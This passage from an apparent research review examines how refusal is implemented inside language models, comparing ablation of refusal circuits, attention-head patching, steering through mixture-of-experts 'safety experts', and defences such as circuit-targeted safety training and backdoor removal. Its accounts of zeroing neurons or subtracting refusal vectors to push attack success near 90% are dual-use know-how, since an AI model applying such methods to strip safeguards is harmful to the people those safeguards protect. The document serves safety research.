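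The evidence that the circuit can refuse by itself is much weaker. Attack success was zero with only about three heads and 1.4% of the neurons left, but it would also be zero for a model that produces nonsense. Yu and colleagues make this point about another experiment, in which a badly trained mask appeared to remove a planted behaviour while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to zero. They did not report whether the isolated refusal circuit could still answer a harmless question.

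*SafeEvo*, which has the same first author, tests whether refusal circuits exist before safety training. It studies the pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. All three refuse some harmful requests, though two have had no safety training. The researchers zeroed each trained circuit and tested the model on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. As a control, they zeroed one random set of neurons, with the same number from each weight matrix as in the circuit.

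| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit zeroed | Random mask zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| | Attack success | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| | Attack success | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusals | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| | Attack success | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

Qwen's 60-point fall in refusals cannot all be attributed to a specialised circuit, because the random mask (last column) lowered refusals by 38 points, nearly two thirds as much, and produced more than half of the rise in attack success. In Mistral, the random mask made refusals slightly more common. The effect specific to the circuit therefore varies a great deal between models, and an investigator who tested only one model could reach a misleading conclusion.

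With 159 prompts, the standard error of the 22.6% is only about 3 points, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the drop, but the choice of random mask might. *SafeEvo* counts each output of an MLP's three weight matrices as a neuron, and zeroing an output of the last matrix removes everything that layer's MLP adds to one dimension of the residual stream. A random mask of nearly 10,000 neurons could include a few that the whole model relies on. Another mask might have left refusals at 55% or lowered them to 5%.

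The trained circuits beat the random mask on both measures in all three models, which is reasonable evidence that they are not arbitrary. The claim that they are complete refusal mechanisms has less support. In a separate test, each circuit run alone refused every harmful request, while the intact models refused only 16% to 48%. A circuit trained on refusals may refuse everything, and the researchers did not report testing the isolated circuits on harmless requests.

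### Refusal heads that the model did not need

*Refusal mechanisms*, a blog post from a research mentoring programme, described an early experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat that reached the opposite conclusion about dependence. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object named. They recorded activations on a harmful request and inserted them, one component at a time, into a run on a harmless one. They then measured the difference between the model's raw scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of the reply.

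The researchers identified six attention heads whose outputs, when inserted at a single token position, made the model hedge about harmless requests. Doubling the inserted values made it refuse outright. For harmful requests, they ablated the six heads and, in a separate test, replaced their outputs with values from a harmless request. The model still refused strongly in both cases. The researchers concluded that the heads were enough to trigger refusal but that other routes through the model could trigger it without them.

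"Enough to trigger" means something different here from sufficiency in a circuit test, because the rest of the model stayed intact. The six heads might only supply a signal of harm that many later components turn into a refusal. The researchers also subtracted an average refusal signal, extracted from these heads, from the stream across several layers, and this did suppress refusal. That is consistent with the ablation result, because subtracting a signal from the stream can also cancel contributions from other components that write in the same direction, while switching off the six heads removes only their own.

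The evidence is informal. The researchers describe the failed ablations in a reply to a reader and give no refusal rates. All the requests share one form, although the researchers report finding four of the same heads with other prompt templates. Still, the result agrees with part of what Zhou and colleagues found in the same model, where shrinking the outputs of heads chosen for a whole set of prompts had almost no effect.

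### Safety experts compared with random ones

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) provide the contrary evidence for mixture-of-experts models in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They tested whether the experts that look important from routing are also the ones that carry a usable refusal signal. They define "safety experts" as those that the router ranks first much more or much less often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

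They used steering instead of ablation. For each expert, they calculated its average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones, then subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it wrote a reply. If safety experts drive refusal, their vectors should suppress it better than those of random experts. The table shows the average attack success for safety experts, then for random ones. The columns differ in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's message.

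| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer safety instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32% and 12% | 20% and 10% | 19% and 13% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25% and 23% | 4% and 21% | 6% and 13% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 27% and 28% | 33% and 27% | 41% and 41% |

The safety experts were significantly better than random ones only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral, random experts did better whenever there was a system prompt. Across all models and settings, the correlation between an expert's routing difference and the refusal score of its vector ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Each test used short replies to 25 prompts, so small differences mean little, but the tests would have detected a strong general link between routing and refusal.

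The counting method may be partly responsible. Marbut and colleagues counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, but the GPT-OSS router uses four experts per token and gives them nearly equal weights, so the top rank carries little information. *SAFEX* also counts one expert per token, although the models it studies use between two and eight.

This experiment undermines calling an expert safety-critical because of its routing statistics alone. It doesn't refute *SAFEX*, even for Mixtral, which both studies cover, because a model may depend on an expert whose average output makes a poor steering vector. *SAFEX* also chose its experts differently, by comparing plain requests with jailbreaks. Marbut and colleagues suggest that their own comparison may find experts that detect harm rather than ones that produce refusals.

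They also found signs that refusal is spread out. The best single expert at any layer and token position recovered on average 78% of the effect of steering a whole layer. An expert restricted to the layer and token position that worked best for whole-layer steering recovered only 54%. With the location fixed, steering through experts recovered 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt but 46% with one. They suggest that attention passes on the operator's instructions while the experts store refusals learned in training. If so, searching a model without a system prompt may find different components than searching the same model deployed with one.

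### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Much of this evidence is consistent with redundancy. If many heads can signal harm, removing six should change little, and removing 50 or more should have a much larger effect. *SafeEvo* also reports that independently trained circuits in the same model could each produce refusals alone, although they overlapped only partly. Their average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.26, far above the value of less than 0.01 expected for random sets of this size. The researchers conclude that the model implements refusal several times over.

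Their own ablation results count against the strongest version of that claim, that the circuits are independent backups. If they were, the model should have kept refusing when one was zeroed, but it almost stopped refusing. Two equally large circuits with an index of 0.26 share about 41% of their neurons, so zeroing one also removes part of the other. The circuits may depend on a common core, with different neurons around it. Some of the differences between them may also be noise, because training for the ablation experiments stopped after only 50 steps. Ablating the shared neurons alone, and then the unshared ones, would help decide between these explanations.

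The type of ablation clearly mattered for Zhou and colleagues, whose equal-attention intervention worked much better than shrinking head outputs. Ablation type can't easily explain the result in *Refusal mechanisms*, where refusal survived both ablation and replacement with values from a harmless prompt. It might explain Qwen's sensitivity to a random mask in *SafeEvo*, since zeroing thousands of neurons also removes the constant part of their outputs. *SafeEvo* zeroed both the circuit and the control, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how much of either effect would remain if average values were used instead.

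Some of the disagreement comes from the outcome measures. In Llama-3-8B, the random mask lowered refusals by 18 points but raised attack success by less than 1. Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers, so a study would report a substantial effect if it counted only refusals and none if it counted only harmful answers. A few replies also count as both refusals and successful attacks, since the two rates for the intact Llama-3-8B add up to nearly 104%.

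Results differ between models even when the method is the same. *SafeEvo* applied one procedure to three models of similar size and found that the random mask lowered refusals by 38 points in one model and 18 in another, but raised them by 6 in the third. Marbut and colleagues found a benefit from safety experts in one of three models. By contrast, the drops in *SAFEX* were all between 19.6 and 22.4 points, even though the number of masked experts ranged from 2 to 12. This consistency makes a chance result less likely, but general damage to the models could still explain the drops.

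Selection on noise is a poor explanation for the largest effects. Yu and colleagues and *SafeEvo* tested their masks on data other than the training prompts, and attack success still rose above 80%. Huang and colleagues chose and tested heads on the same prompts, but their ranking didn't use the replies, so it couldn't favour heads that happened to score well. Noise is more likely to affect which components a search selects. In *SAFEX*, requiring experts to rank high in every sample changed the selected set enough to triple its effect.

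### Uses in defence

The ablation experiments could help someone remove a model's safeguards, as *SafeEvo* acknowledges, but only if they had access to the model's weights. The same studies use their findings to make safety training more robust or more precise.

Huang and colleagues try to spread refusal over more heads. They fine-tune a model on its own refusals of 256 harmful instructions while switching off half of the heads at random, so that refusal can't depend on any fixed group of heads. They mix in harmless instructions with all heads active to preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as the researchers masked the highest-scoring heads.

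The trained models also resisted jailbreaks better. Across four attacks, the original models gave harmful replies between 38% and 100% of the time. After training, three of the models did so 2% of the time or less, and the fourth between 1% and 21%. Refusal of harmless but alarming requests changed by less than 2.5 points in every model, and the largest loss on a standard ability test was about 2.5 points. However, the main results compare each trained model with the original, not with one trained on the same data with all heads active, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching off heads.

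By contrast, *SafeEvo* confines safety training to the neurons of a refusal circuit. The next table compares this with fine-tuning the whole model by LoRA, a common method that trains small matrices added to the weights, and with training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. In each cell, the first figure is attack success on HarmBench and the second is the refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, so lower is better for both. All three methods used example refusals as training data.

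| Model | Before training | Whole model | Random neurons | Circuit neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3%, 0.8% | 17.0%, 18.8% | 18.9%, 2.8% | 5.7%, 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0%, 5.2% | 0.6%, 28.4% | 20.8%, 5.6% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6%, 0.8% | 0.6%, 7.6% | 9.4%, 5.2% | 2.5%, 5.6% |

Training random neurons also kept unnecessary refusals low, so much of that benefit comes from changing few parameters rather than from choosing the right ones. The choice of neurons mainly affected safety. Averaged over four training runs per model, attack success was 7 to 15 points lower for circuit neurons than for random ones. For Llama, the worst run with circuit neurons beat the best of 18 runs with random neurons. These random-neuron runs are a far stronger control than the single random mask in the ablation experiment, but the comparison shows that the circuit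 neurons are a good place to add refusal, not that the original model's refusals depend on them. For Qwen and Mistral, the researchers also trained a smaller set of neurons than they ablated.

The advantage did not hold when the researchers instead trained Qwen on pairs of better and worse replies. Attack success fell to zero with either set of neurons, and the circuit neurons led to more unnecessary refusals (17.6%, compared with 8.0% for the other set). Training on example refusals also gave weaker protection against harmful requests that resemble safe ones. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, training the circuit neurons lowered attack success for Llama only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while training the whole model lowered it to 50.5%.

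Yu and colleagues used a circuit to protect safety during later training. When they fine-tuned a model to be more helpful, the share of harmless replies on AdvBench fell from 95.0% to 89.3% with ordinary LoRA, but stayed at about 94% when they kept the safety circuit fixed. They also removed backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. In a Llama model they had trained to refuse whenever it saw a trigger, deleting 0.42% of the neurons cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to at most 0.4%, with little effect on general ability. Removal was less complete for a backdoor that made the same model mislabel news articles, where the trigger still worked 30% of the time on new data.

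Random controls matter for these defences too. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training randomly chosen experts also made a model highly resistant to the attack used in training. The paper therefore warns that success against one attack doesn't show that training repaired the right experts. Training random experts had side effects that training targeted ones mostly avoided, including more refusals of safe prompts in XSTest and larger losses of general ability on most benchmarks.

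A developer can also decide in advance where a capability will be, instead of searching for it afterwards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this for hazardous knowledge rather than refusal, by moving it into added experts that can be deleted. In one setting, deleting them lowered the score on a hazardous-knowledge test by 18.9 points and the MMLU score by 1.8. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of original experts from each layer, in five random draws.
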